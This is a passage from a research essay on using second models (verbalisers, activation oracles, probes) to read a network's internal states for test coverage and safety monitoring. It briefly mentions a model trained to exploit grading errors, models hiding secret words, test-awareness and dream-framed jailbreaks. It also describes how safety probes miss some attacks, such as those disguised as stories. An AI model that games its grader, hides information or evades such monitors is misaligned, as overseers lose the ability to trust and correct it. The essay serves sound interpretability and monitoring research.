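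These questions come from SynthSys, a dataset with 80 attributes such as employment and marital status. Its labels suit internal states better than LatentQA's because a conversation was kept only if the target model's own answers to several questions were consistent with the attribute. If a driving network could answer questions, a fog run would not be labelled "person ahead" when the network gave no sign of having registered a person. A network that only steers and brakes produces much less behaviour to check.

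Huang and colleagues trained on 78 attributes and tested on the remaining two, age and gender. With enough text in the first stage, the decoder did about as well on this task as a LatentQA reader that received the full activations, even though the decoder received only 16 concepts for each activation.

The 16-concept limit reduced performance more on another task, which involved jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it would normally refuse, for example by presenting bomb-making instructions as part of a dream. The researchers ran the decoder on the activations for such prompts and asked what the assistant was thinking about. On the dream prompts, it recognised the harmful request in 50% of cases, while every other method was below 30%. But with a more complicated jailbreak, success more than tripled when they removed the limit and gave the decoder the whole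 vector, so the list of 16 concepts had evidently left out relevant information.

A verification engineer could skip the decoder and count which of the 32,768 concepts the tests have activated, but the concepts' labels could be hard to interpret. In one example, the target model has learned that its user is probably male, and the decoder is asked about the user's gender. Two of the relevant active concepts are labeled "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder can use these concepts, but an engineer reading a coverage report would see "Jeff" and "Luis" marked as covered and might not guess why. When Huang and colleagues planted a known concept in the activations, they found that a standard sparse autoencoder surfaced more relevant concepts than their encoder. They suggest that a sparse autoencoder may still be the best choice for a dictionary.

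Some concepts also stop activating during training. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third stopped reaching the top 16 altogether. A coverage report would include each of these as a concept that no test could cover. Adding a training term that pushes inactive concepts towards activations that nearly trigger them kept over 90% of concepts in use.

### Free text and fixed fields

Measuring coverage requires a log that records the same fields, with the same possible values, for every run. The verbaliser instead produces free text, with four or five observations per activation. If none of them mentions a person, the network may have missed the person or the text may have left her out. Engineers could perhaps use a mention as evidence that "person ahead" was on, but they couldn't use the lack of one to show that it was off, which is what the finding in the fog example depends on.

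A question-answering reader can supply both values. The procedure would be roughly this:

1. Engineers write a list of questions, each with a fixed set of answers.
2. They fix the layer and the moment at which to read, such as half a second before the car brakes.
3. After each run, the reader answers every question separately, using only the activations.
4. The program logs the answers and crosses them with the scenarios.

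Here is an invented result for three yes-or-no questions, with 100 runs of each scenario. The numbers are counts of "yes":

| Scenario | Person ahead? | Vehicle ahead? | Poor visibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian by day | 98 | 2 | 1 |
| Pedestrian in fog | 3 | 4 | 96 |
| Pedestrian painted on a bus | 59 | 97 | 2 |

Each question has two possible answers in each scenario, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 items to cover. Each has occurred at least once, so coverage is 18 of 18. Three answers filled the hole in the fog row, but they may be wrong.

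This would happen often. Suppose the reader is right 97% of the time, as the oracle was about gender, and "person ahead" is off in all 100 fog runs. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "yes", which is enough to hide the hole, is $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%.

Engineers could require at least ten visits before an item counts as covered. This would lower coverage in the table to 10 of 18 and leave the fog cell empty again. Ten or more false answers in 100 runs would occur only about once in a thousand such experiments, but this estimate assumes that errors are independent, and 100 similar pictures of fog may mislead the reader in the same way. The rule also discards states that do occur, but only in a few runs. It would be sensible to check the three "yes" runs individually, perhaps also with an ordinary probe.

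The wording of the questions also has to stay fixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalisers into question-answering readers and found that simple rewording moved scores by about 10% in either direction. If an engineer improved the wording of a question between two releases, their coverage figures would not be comparable. Retraining the network causes less trouble for a reader than for a dictionary of features, because Karvonen and colleagues' oracles worked on altered versions of their target model without further training. However, each altered model had learned only one narrow behaviour, and a bigger update might need a new reader.

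Adding a new field is easier than with probes. To add "cyclist ahead", an engineer would write a question instead of collecting labeled pictures and training a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles generalised to seven sets of yes-or-no questions outside their training, including whether a headline was about China and whether a sentence was in a given language. But the question also gives the reader a hint. When asked about cyclists, it may give a plausible answer for that kind of road even if the activations contain nothing about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted text for this reason.

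The two kinds of reader would work well together. Engineers could run a verbaliser on a small sample of runs and look for states that nobody had thought of, such as "large grey area". They could then add a question about each one and use the other reader, which takes less compute, to count the answers over all the runs. This is Hollander's loop for finding missing words, except that the suggestions would come from the network's activations rather than from people looking at pictures.

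Parts of this exist. SynthSys is a fixed list of attributes with fixed answers, including "none of the above" for when the model has assumed nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead turned free text into a yes-or-no field. For each conversation, they took 50 random tokens from the model's replies, produced a text for each, and had another model judge whether the text indicated that the target suspected it was in a test. They marked the conversation if any of the 50 judgments was "yes". On 186 texts that two of the researchers also judged by hand, they agreed with the automatic judge 97% of the time.

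They did this for 16 sets of test conversations and for several kinds of ordinary use. The result is a crossing, with a row for each situation and one internal state that is on or off. Sampling only 50 random tokens can miss a brief state, and a coverage table built this way would have the same weakness. In one set of long conversations, the sampled tokens revealed suspicion of a test less often than the model stated it in writing, because the suspicion took up only a small part of the reply. Readings of a driving network might likewise miss a pedestrian that the network registers for a quarter of a second between two readings.

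Huang and colleagues used the answers to score the decoder, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used theirs to compare how often the state appeared in different situations. Neither group measured test coverage. To do that with either set of answers, someone would still have to look for gaps in the tests and write new ones to fill them.

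## Whether the second model's reports are true

In the invented results for the fog, the reader answered "yes" to "Person ahead?" in only 3 runs out of 100. Before engineers treat the other 97 as a discovery about the driving network, they need to know how far to trust the reader. It can mislead them in several ways:

- It may output something false, such as "no" when the activations do represent a person.
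- It may output something true that the network doesn't use. The activations may represent the pedestrian while the car brakes for a grey patch.
- It may leave out what matters. Every answer about people, vehicles and visibility could be right while the car brakes for something nobody asked about.

Test scores for readers mostly measure how often their answers are false. A reader could get a perfect score and still describe states that don't affect the network's output, or miss the one that does.

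### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that training can produce a second model whose reports are right in every case people can check and wrong in the rest. In their example, an AI system operates a vault containing a diamond and predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. To predict that video, the network probably has to represent the theft somewhere, but a person watching would see a diamond. So the researchers would train a second model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the network's internal state. People supply the training answers for cases they feel sure about.

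Two very different reporters fit those answers. A direct translator puts the network's state into words. A human simulator uses the same state to work out what the video will show, and outputs what a person watching it would believe. Let $s(x)$ be the answer that the network's state supports in case $x$, and $h(x)$ the answer a person would give. On a set $D$ of labeled cases, the numbers of mistakes are

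$$\text{translator: } |\{x \in D : s(x) \neq h(x)\}|, \qquad \text{human simulator: } 0$$

The translator can tie at best. For the car, the two might answer "Person ahead?" like this:

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian by day | yes | yes |
| Empty road by day | no | no |
| Child behind a van, whose shadow the network has picked up | yes | no |
| Pedestrian in fog whom the network has missed | no | yes |

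The last row assumes the labeler knows from the simulation script that the child is there. With a million more pictures of pedestrians by day and empty roads, the two reporters would still score equally. With pictures of the hidden child or the fog, the human simulator would score higher, because the label is whatever the labeler believes.

Better labelers solve part of this problem. An engineer running a simulation knows where the child is and can correct that label. This would be progress for Christiano, Cotra and Xu, who want the truth about the diamond. But internal-state coverage requires the truth about the network, which the simulator's labels don't provide.

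Since labels can't separate the reporters, the proposed remedies rely on some other difference between them. Researchers could penalise complicated reporters, on the theory that a model of a person is complicated. But translation may get more complicated as networks grow, while modelling a person doesn't, so translation may eventually be the more complicated of the two. They could penalise slow reporters, because imitating someone's reasoning takes computation, but so may translating from an unfamiliar representation. Checking that the answers to related questions agree doesn't help if the modelled person's beliefs are consistent. Researchers could also discourage the reporter from using the parts of the network that predict the video, but it might reconstruct the video from the other parts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that works even in the worst case. None of these does, though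 some might still work on real networks.

A later experiment had encouraging results. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Simple probes, especially in the middle layers, usually still found the right answer. The researchers measured how well true answers ranked above false ones. The models' outputs did worse on this measure when Bob appeared, and the best probing method recovered 89% of that loss, or 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. So a probe can behave like a translator without any special remedy, at least when researchers have created the gap between what a model represents and what it outputs.

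### Claims that are false

Verbalisers imitate Claude's summaries only at the start of their training. After that, training rewards any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, even if some of the text's claims are false.

Researchers can check claims about the text the target model has just read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and judge such claims in explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage didn't refer to. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims. For a driving network, "poor visibility" is more like a theme and "cyclist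 in a red jacket" is a detail. "Person ahead", the most important field in the table, is probably somewhere in between.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two weak signs that a claim is true. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations for neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tends to raise the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, though this is unreliable for any single text.

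The reconstruction error had looked like a way to check the words against the activation without any labels. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that puts this in doubt. Its authors trained one verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from Claude's usual summaries, and another from summaries that they had asked Claude to make false:

| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
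|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, before main training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained, after | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims, before main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims, after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The reconstructor rebuilt the activations nearly as well from almost entirely false explanations as from normal ones, possibly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A verbaliser trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with that word, reached 0.67. The main training did remove padding. When every summary ended with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the verbaliser stopped producing that sentence within 100 rounds. However, a false statement can survive if it varies with the activation in a way the reconstructor can learn.

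The model was small, the training set was a fifth of the usual size, and even the normal verbaliser did far worse than Anthropic's, so these percentages may not hold for larger models. But Anthropic's verbaliser for Opus 4.6 also suggests that a higher reconstruction score need not mean more true claims, since it made many more true claims than either of these verbalisers with a lower score, 0.61.

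Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed 12 training runs of verbalisers for Qwen3-8B over 500 rounds. Results on every test improved greatly in the first 100 rounds. After that, the verbalisers kept getting better at detecting secret words and artificially injected concepts for most of the training, but got worse at identifying the period in which a book was written and at naming a technique the model could have used to solve a maths problem. Meanwhile, the reconstruction score kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information which helps rebuild the activation gradually displaces information that an auditor would rather have.

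They also tried rewarding true claims directly, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Adding this reward for 50 extra rounds at the end of training made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they used a similar reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. For example, given a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary verbaliser wrongly placed the event at Loyola Chicago. The verbaliser trained with the reward described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university, which is correct but would also fit many other notices.

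### What readers leave out

Omissions are harder to measure than false claims, because nobody can list everything that an activation contains. Researchers need a state that they know is there. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, used secret words again. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without ever stating it. They then trained activation oracles on identical tasks, varying only the model that supplied the activations. One would expect an oracle to be best at reading the kind of model it was trained on. For models trained only to give hints, the opposite happened:

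| Source of the oracle's training activations | Found the exact word | Found the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no secret | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the secret word of the model it was trained on. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on a model whose secret was "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a model whose secret was "moon" did the reverse.

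The information was still present in the oracle's late layers, where a probe could identify the word at well above the 20% expected from guessing. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 partly restored its ability to output the word. The oracle probably learned to disregard the secret because it left a trace in all the training activations but was hardly ever part of the right answer, though the experiments don't establish this. The study covers one model and five words. When the secret-keeping models had also learned to refuse direct questions, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

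This is a reason for carmakers to be careful about retraining the reader for every release of the driving network. If a new release has a fault that leaves a trace in every activation, the new reader may learn to ignore that trace. Keeping the old reader as well would take little effort, and the carmaker could then look at the runs where the two readers' reports differ.

A verbaliser can also miss information because it is given activations from the wrong layer. For six of the secret words in Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the ordinary verbaliser did better with activations from an early layer than with those from the layer it had been trained on. A version that received 28 layers at once found these words more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in its grading. A verbaliser for a layer just before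 the middle often named this motive, while verbalisers for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only some of the resulting habits.

Some internal states may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training. A model may be unable to describe its own trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations, and a verbaliser may have the same limitation because it starts out as a copy of that model. They call this concern speculative and report that it hasn't obstructed their audits so far. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles at least show that a reader can represent a concept internally and still fail to name it.

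### Whether the reader adds anything to the input

A reader may also be right simply because it can recover the picture from the activations. It can then describe the road as well as a model that has seen the picture, but its answers are not evidence of how the network processed it. The experiment with invented biographies controlled for this by leaving the facts out of the input. Another control is to give a different model only the input and check whether it does just as well.

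*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short script. When the function's parameters were called "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. An automated investigator produced thousands of explanations for behaviour like this, along with the experiments behind them.

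The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Edits that changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points counted as effective, and those that changed it by 15 or less counted as ineffective. In some conditions, Opus could also consult an activation oracle, a verbaliser or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of two target models, and the result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The tools' outputs nearly always included both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. The verbaliser's outputs described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the effective edits.

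In the fog case, a verification engineer would similarly ask whether the car would still brake if the pedestrian weren't there. On this evidence, a reader that correctly lists "pedestrian" and "braking" may be no help in answering that question.

The comparison also depends on which model gets the input. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when given a verbaliser's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when given the text. The verbaliser had evidently brought out information that Qwen represented but couldn't report. However, Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. If a stronger model can get the same facts from the input, engineers don't need the verbaliser to learn them, though it may still reveal something about the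 network.

For a driving network, the control would be a describer that sees only the camera pictures. The useful additions to the list of scenarios come mostly from runs in which the reader and the describer disagree, as they should in the fog. But they also disagree whenever either of them is wrong.

### States that make no difference

In the GPT-2 experiment with sentences about giving, Munigety also tested whether the features that matched names affected the model's answers. The model normally preferred the right name by 3.73 points on its internal scale. Removing one feature lowered the preference for its name by about 0.7 points, but with all fifteen features removed at once, the model still got 98% of the sentences right. The features that distinguished names most cleanly tended to have less effect (the correlation was −0.56), although this comes from a handful of features in one small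 model. When Munigety changed the wording of the sentences, the features often stayed active, so a coverage table would have recorded them as covered, but they lost much of their influence on the answers.

To find out whether the network uses a reported state, researchers can change that state and watch the behaviour. With a verbaliser they can do this by editing its text. Let $z$ be the original explanation, $z'$ the edited one and $R$ the reconstructor. The change to the activation $\mathbf{h}$ is

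$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z), \qquad \mathbf{h} \rightarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets its strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot. They replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, and "habit" with "house". With a strong enough change, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced made little sense.

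Adding anything mouse-like to an activation might make the word "mouse" more likely, so another of their experiments is better evidence. They asked Opus for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always answered with an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting vector to the activation. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change. Their edit added no mention of odd numbers, so its effect must have come through the model's representation of the reward.

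Engineers could try the same on the car by editing "large grey area ahead" to "clear road ahead". If the car stops braking, and random changes of the same size don't have this effect, the network probably uses that state. If the car still brakes, the network may not use the state, it may have a second copy elsewhere, or the edit may have been too crude. Munigety's 98% has the same ambiguity, because the fifteen features accounted for less than a third of the variance in the activations.

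### Checks with known answers

Other checks look for readings that would have come out the same whatever the network had learned. A powerful probe can learn almost any set of labels, so its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by training a second probe on meaningless labels. They give each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. The useful figure is the difference:

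$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For a car, engineers could give each simulated street a random label. Suppose a large probe is right about pedestrians 97% of the time and about the random street labels 92% of the time, while a small probe scores 95% and 60%. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores, which is 35 points for the small probe and 5 for the large one, so the small probe is better evidence that the network represents pedestrians.

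In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran a similar test on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a decision. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. Some methods produced nearly the same maps, so those maps can't have shown what the network had learned. A model that reads another network's activations needs this sort of test too. A simple version is to keep the question "Person ahead?" and swap in activations from an empty road. If the answer is still "yes", it is coming from the question rather than the activations.

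Neither check gives an error rate. To measure one, engineers need to plant states, as in the experiments with secret words. Bazzani and Mossing also planted 58 concepts by adding a vector for each one to Qwen's activations, and counted how often the verbaliser mentioned it. Suppose engineers add "person ahead" to the activations in 200 runs on an empty road and leave 200 similar runs alone. If the reader answers "yes" in 180 of the altered runs and 10 of the unaltered ones, it detects the state 90% of the time and has a false-positive rate of 5%.

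These figures may be too favourable. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues point out that all three tools they tested had helped investigators in earlier studies of planted behaviour but gave no help with behaviour that arose naturally. A planted state may be unusually strong or tidy.

When researchers can't plant a state in the model, they can change the circumstances and check whether the reading moves in the right direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They compared test conversations with real ones, rewrote tests to look more realistic, and strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested. The readings generally moved as expected. However, the researchers warn that the readings are only relative. If the verbaliser's texts indicate suspicion in 20% of conversations, the model wasn't necessarily suspicious in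 20% of them.

### How errors fill in a coverage table

In August 2016, Hollander wrote for Foretellix that he expected imperfect explanations to help with coverage. However, a single false positive is enough to fill a coverage cell.

If a state never occurs in some scenario, and the reader has a false-positive rate of $f$ in each run, the chance of false coverage in $n$ independent runs is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

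With $f = 5\%$ and 20 runs, the chance that a cell that should stay empty is wrongly marked as covered is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. In a table with 200 such cells, about 128 will be wrongly marked. More testing raises this chance, to over 99% after 100 runs.

Requiring several hits helps, at a price. The last column here is for a state that really does occur, in one run out of ten, with a reader that detects it 90% of the time:

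| Hits required | Never occurs, 20 runs | Never occurs, 100 runs | Occurs in 10% of runs, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 99% | 95% |
| 2 | 26% | 96% | 77% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% | 52% |
| 4 | 2% | 74% | 28% |

With 20 runs, requiring three hits reduces false coverage to 8%, but the real state then looks uncovered about half the time. The required number of hits also has to rise with the number of runs. With 100 runs, it takes ten hits to reduce false coverage to about 3%.

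Engineers can instead correct for the error rate. If the state occurs in a share $p$ of runs and the reader detects it with probability $d$, the share of "yes" answers should be $q = pd + (1-p)f$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

With $f = 5\%$ and $d = 90\%$, the 3 "yes" answers in 100 fog runs give an estimate of about −2% for $p$. A share can't be negative, so these answers are no evidence that the state ever occurred. Allowing for chance, though, it could still occur in up to about 3% of fog runs.

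But if $f$ is 1%, the same three answers imply that the state occurred in about 2% of runs, so the cell isn't empty. The correction therefore requires an accurate value of $f$, which takes many runs to measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations as showing suspicion of a test, and took that 4% as their approximate noise floor. But 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Over 20 runs, a rate of 0.5% would give a 10% chance of false coverage, and a rate of 14% would give a 95% chance.

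Taking many readings from each run further increases the number of errors. In Bazzani and Mossing's test of whether a verbaliser reveals that the model has made something up, the false-positive rate was about 1%. If engineers took 50 independent readings per run at that rate and counted a state as present whenever any reading was positive, they would flag about 40% of the runs in which it was absent.

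Missed states also cause false coverage, because the table has cells for a state being off. If the reader misses the pedestrian in 2 of 100 daylight runs, it fills the cell "pedestrian by day, state off", which engineers want to stay empty. They would then look for a dangerous fault that doesn't exist.

All of this assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for similar pictures of fog. Using two readers has the same weakness, because readers trained on the same data will share many of their mistakes. If their errors were independent, the chance of both being wrong would be 0.25% per run, down from 5% for one reader, and the chance of false coverage over 20 runs would be about 5%. Varying the street, the weather and the wording of the question is safer.

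### Who verifies the verifier

In his comment on Foretellix's September 2016 post, Gil called this the classical problem of "how do we verify the test bench correctness?" A test bench is the program that runs the tests and checks the results, and it has bugs like any other program. Chip engineers have never fully solved this problem. They review the code and sometimes deliberately put a bug into the design to see whether the test bench catches it.

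Developers can't usefully review the weights of the second model, the reader, but they can plant a known state in the first model and check whether the reader reports it, much as they would plant a bug to check a test suite. The test plan needs to cover every state the reader is supposed to report, in every kind of weather. A reader that detects planted pedestrian states on clear days still needs to be tested in fog.

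Current research often uses a language model to judge what the reader has written, which adds another learned system. Claude models graded the claims in the studies by Fraser-Taliente and by Bazzani and Mossing, and in the study of false summaries. If the judge and the reader come from the same company, they may share weaknesses. Checking by hand helps, but it covers only a small sample.

The regress stops when a check doesn't depend on a model's opinion. In the study of prompt edits, the researchers ran the target model again and counted how often its behaviour changed, so the outcome didn't depend on whether the AI investigator's explanation was right, although a model still had to recognise the behaviour in each response. When engineers plant a state, they already know the answer. A linear probe is also easier to verify than a reader, since it is one weighted sum and engineers can run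 a control task on it in minutes. They could use probes for the few states that matter most and inspect any run in which the probe and the reader disagree.

These tests have to be repeated when the network or the reader changes. Training a network against its reader, for instance by rewarding harmless-looking readouts, can also make the reader unreliable. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises this worry about verbalisers.

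How thoroughly the second model's answers need to be verified depends on what engineers use them for. A wrong answer wastes an afternoon if engineers are only choosing which fog runs to examine first, but it can leave the fault in the car if they rely on it to decide that fog needs no more testing.

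## What readable internals add to testing, monitoring and audits

Readings of a network's internals are most widely used in monitoring, where a wrong reading does the least harm. A monitor runs alongside a deployed system and raises an alarm when something looks unusual or dangerous. If a person or a slower program checks each alarm before it triggers any action, the monitor only has to be right often enough to justify the checking.

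### Alarms for unfamiliar patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor from the simplest internal states there are, neurons that are on or off:

1. After training, run the training pictures through the network again. Whenever it gets one right, save the on-or-off pattern of a layer near the output, with a separate collection for each class.
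2. Add every pattern that differs from a saved one in at most $\gamma$ neurons.
3. In operation, look for each new picture's pattern in the collection for the class that the network has chosen. If it isn't there, raise an alarm.

Suppose the layer has three neurons, the only saved pattern is 001, and $\gamma$ is 1. The collection also contains 101, 011 and 000, and the pattern 110 sets off the alarm. In effect, the monitor measures internal-state coverage using the training data instead of tests, and each alarm means the network is in a state that training did not reach.

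The program stores the collections as decision diagrams, which can handle about 200 neurons in practice. For larger layers, it monitors only the neurons that most influence the decision.

The choice of $\gamma$ matters a great deal. One of the networks read handwritten digits and got 119 out of 10,000 wrong. For that many pictures, the paper's percentages work out like this:

| Neurons allowed to differ | Alarms | Alarms where the network was wrong | Share of all errors caught |
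|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

At the last setting, nearly a third of the alarms flag real errors, which is impressive for such a crude method, but the monitor misses 100 of the 119 errors. In a similar test on stop signs, over half of the alarms flagged errors at $\gamma = 3$. The percentages fit a set of 240 pictures, which would mean that 6 of 11 alarms flagged errors.

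Cheng and colleagues stress that an alarm always means the pattern is absent from the collection, so it isn't a statistical guess. They think this should make the monitor easier to certify. However, the network can still make a mistake when the pattern is familiar, or be right when it isn't. If the driving network's training data included foggy roads on which braking was right, the monitor would have saved those patterns, and the 100 fog runs might not set off any alarms. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) surveys later versions that record the range of each neuron's values or use several bits per neuron. These have the same limit because they also compare new states with old ones.

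### Probes on live traffic

Google has put probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini models, and Anthropic has run them on real traffic to Claude. Both companies use them to detect dangerous requests, and both have published the probes' error rates alongside those of monitors that read only the text.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system, which is meant to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every layer of the model at every token and averages its score over recent tokens, so that one odd token does not raise an alarm. If the average passes a threshold, a second language model reads the conversation, and the final score is a weighted average of the two:

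$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues compare the system with three that have no probe:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
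| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Using a probe clearly reduces computation. Reading activations that the model has already computed takes almost no extra work, so the system with a probe needs about an eighth as much computation as the least demanding system without one. The gain in robustness is much less certain. Attackers found one serious weakness in the probe system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the two-classifier system. If the two were equally robust, a result at least this favorable to the probe system would still occur about half the time.

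A better sign that the internals add information comes from about 7,000 stored conversations in which people had tried to get past the safeguards. The probe alone nearly matched a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together beat either one, as well as a pair of text classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with those of the text classifiers than the text classifiers' scores were with each other. That may be because activations contain something the text doesn't make obvious, or only because a different kind of detector makes different mistakes. For a monitor, either is useful. (The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.)

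Google's probes look for requests that would help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compare many designs with Gemini models that have instructions to classify the request. Here is the probe they selected beside Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
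| False alarms on ordinary long requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. But if one request in 10,000 were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce about 70 false alarms for each attack. The researchers therefore rely on the probe alone only when its score is very high or very low, and use Gemini Flash for scores in between. Using Gemini Flash on 8% of requests gave a lower overall error than using it on all of them, although the uncertainty is wide.

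The simplest probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts because it averaged its score over the whole prompt. If 20 consecutive tokens score 5 and the other 9,980 score −1, the average is −0.99 and the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens gives 5. Training on long prompts would also have worked, at 22 times the training cost, but only if the researchers had known that long prompts were a problem. An engineer who had tested the simplest probe only on short prompts would have thought it mediocre rather than useless.

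The training labels for these probes record whether a request is dangerous, which is the right information for blocking requests. Because the labels don't record what the model represents internally, the probes do not solve the problem of the car in the fog.

Each new model also needs a new probe. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, ask how good it will be before anyone trains it. They measure error as the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmless example above a harmful one, so guessing gives 0.5. For a model with $N$ billion parameters and a probe with $D$ labelled examples, they find

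$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

where $E(N)$ is the lowest error that any number of labels can reach. For detecting false statements in the Qwen2.5 family of models, $A$ is 0.15, $\alpha$ is 0.22 and $B$ is 3,400. A 7-billion-parameter model should then have an error of about 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000. After that, more labels hardly help, because the floor is just under 0.10.

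When fitted on the smaller models of a family, the formula predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Such forecasts would be useful to a vehicle developer, but all 20 models were language models, and the constants differed between families. If driving networks, which are often small because they have to run in a car, have a similar error floor, some of their states may stay hard to read however many pictures people label.

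### Predicting and sorting failures

In driving research, readings of a network's internals have mostly been heatmaps, which mark the parts of the picture that influenced a decision. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict the steering errors of a first one, and counted an error of five degrees as unsafe. The second network predicted the errors better from the first network's heatmaps than from the camera pictures, so the heatmaps made something about the coming error easier to find.

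*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that predicts a driving network's failures without needing examples of failure. The program learns what the network's attention maps normally look like, scores how unusual each new map is, and warns when the score is too high. In simulated tests with bad weather, poor light and deliberately damaged networks, it predicted 98% of the misbehaviours, up to three seconds ahead, and did better than an existing failure predictor. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 42 metres in three seconds, which is usually enough distance to stop.

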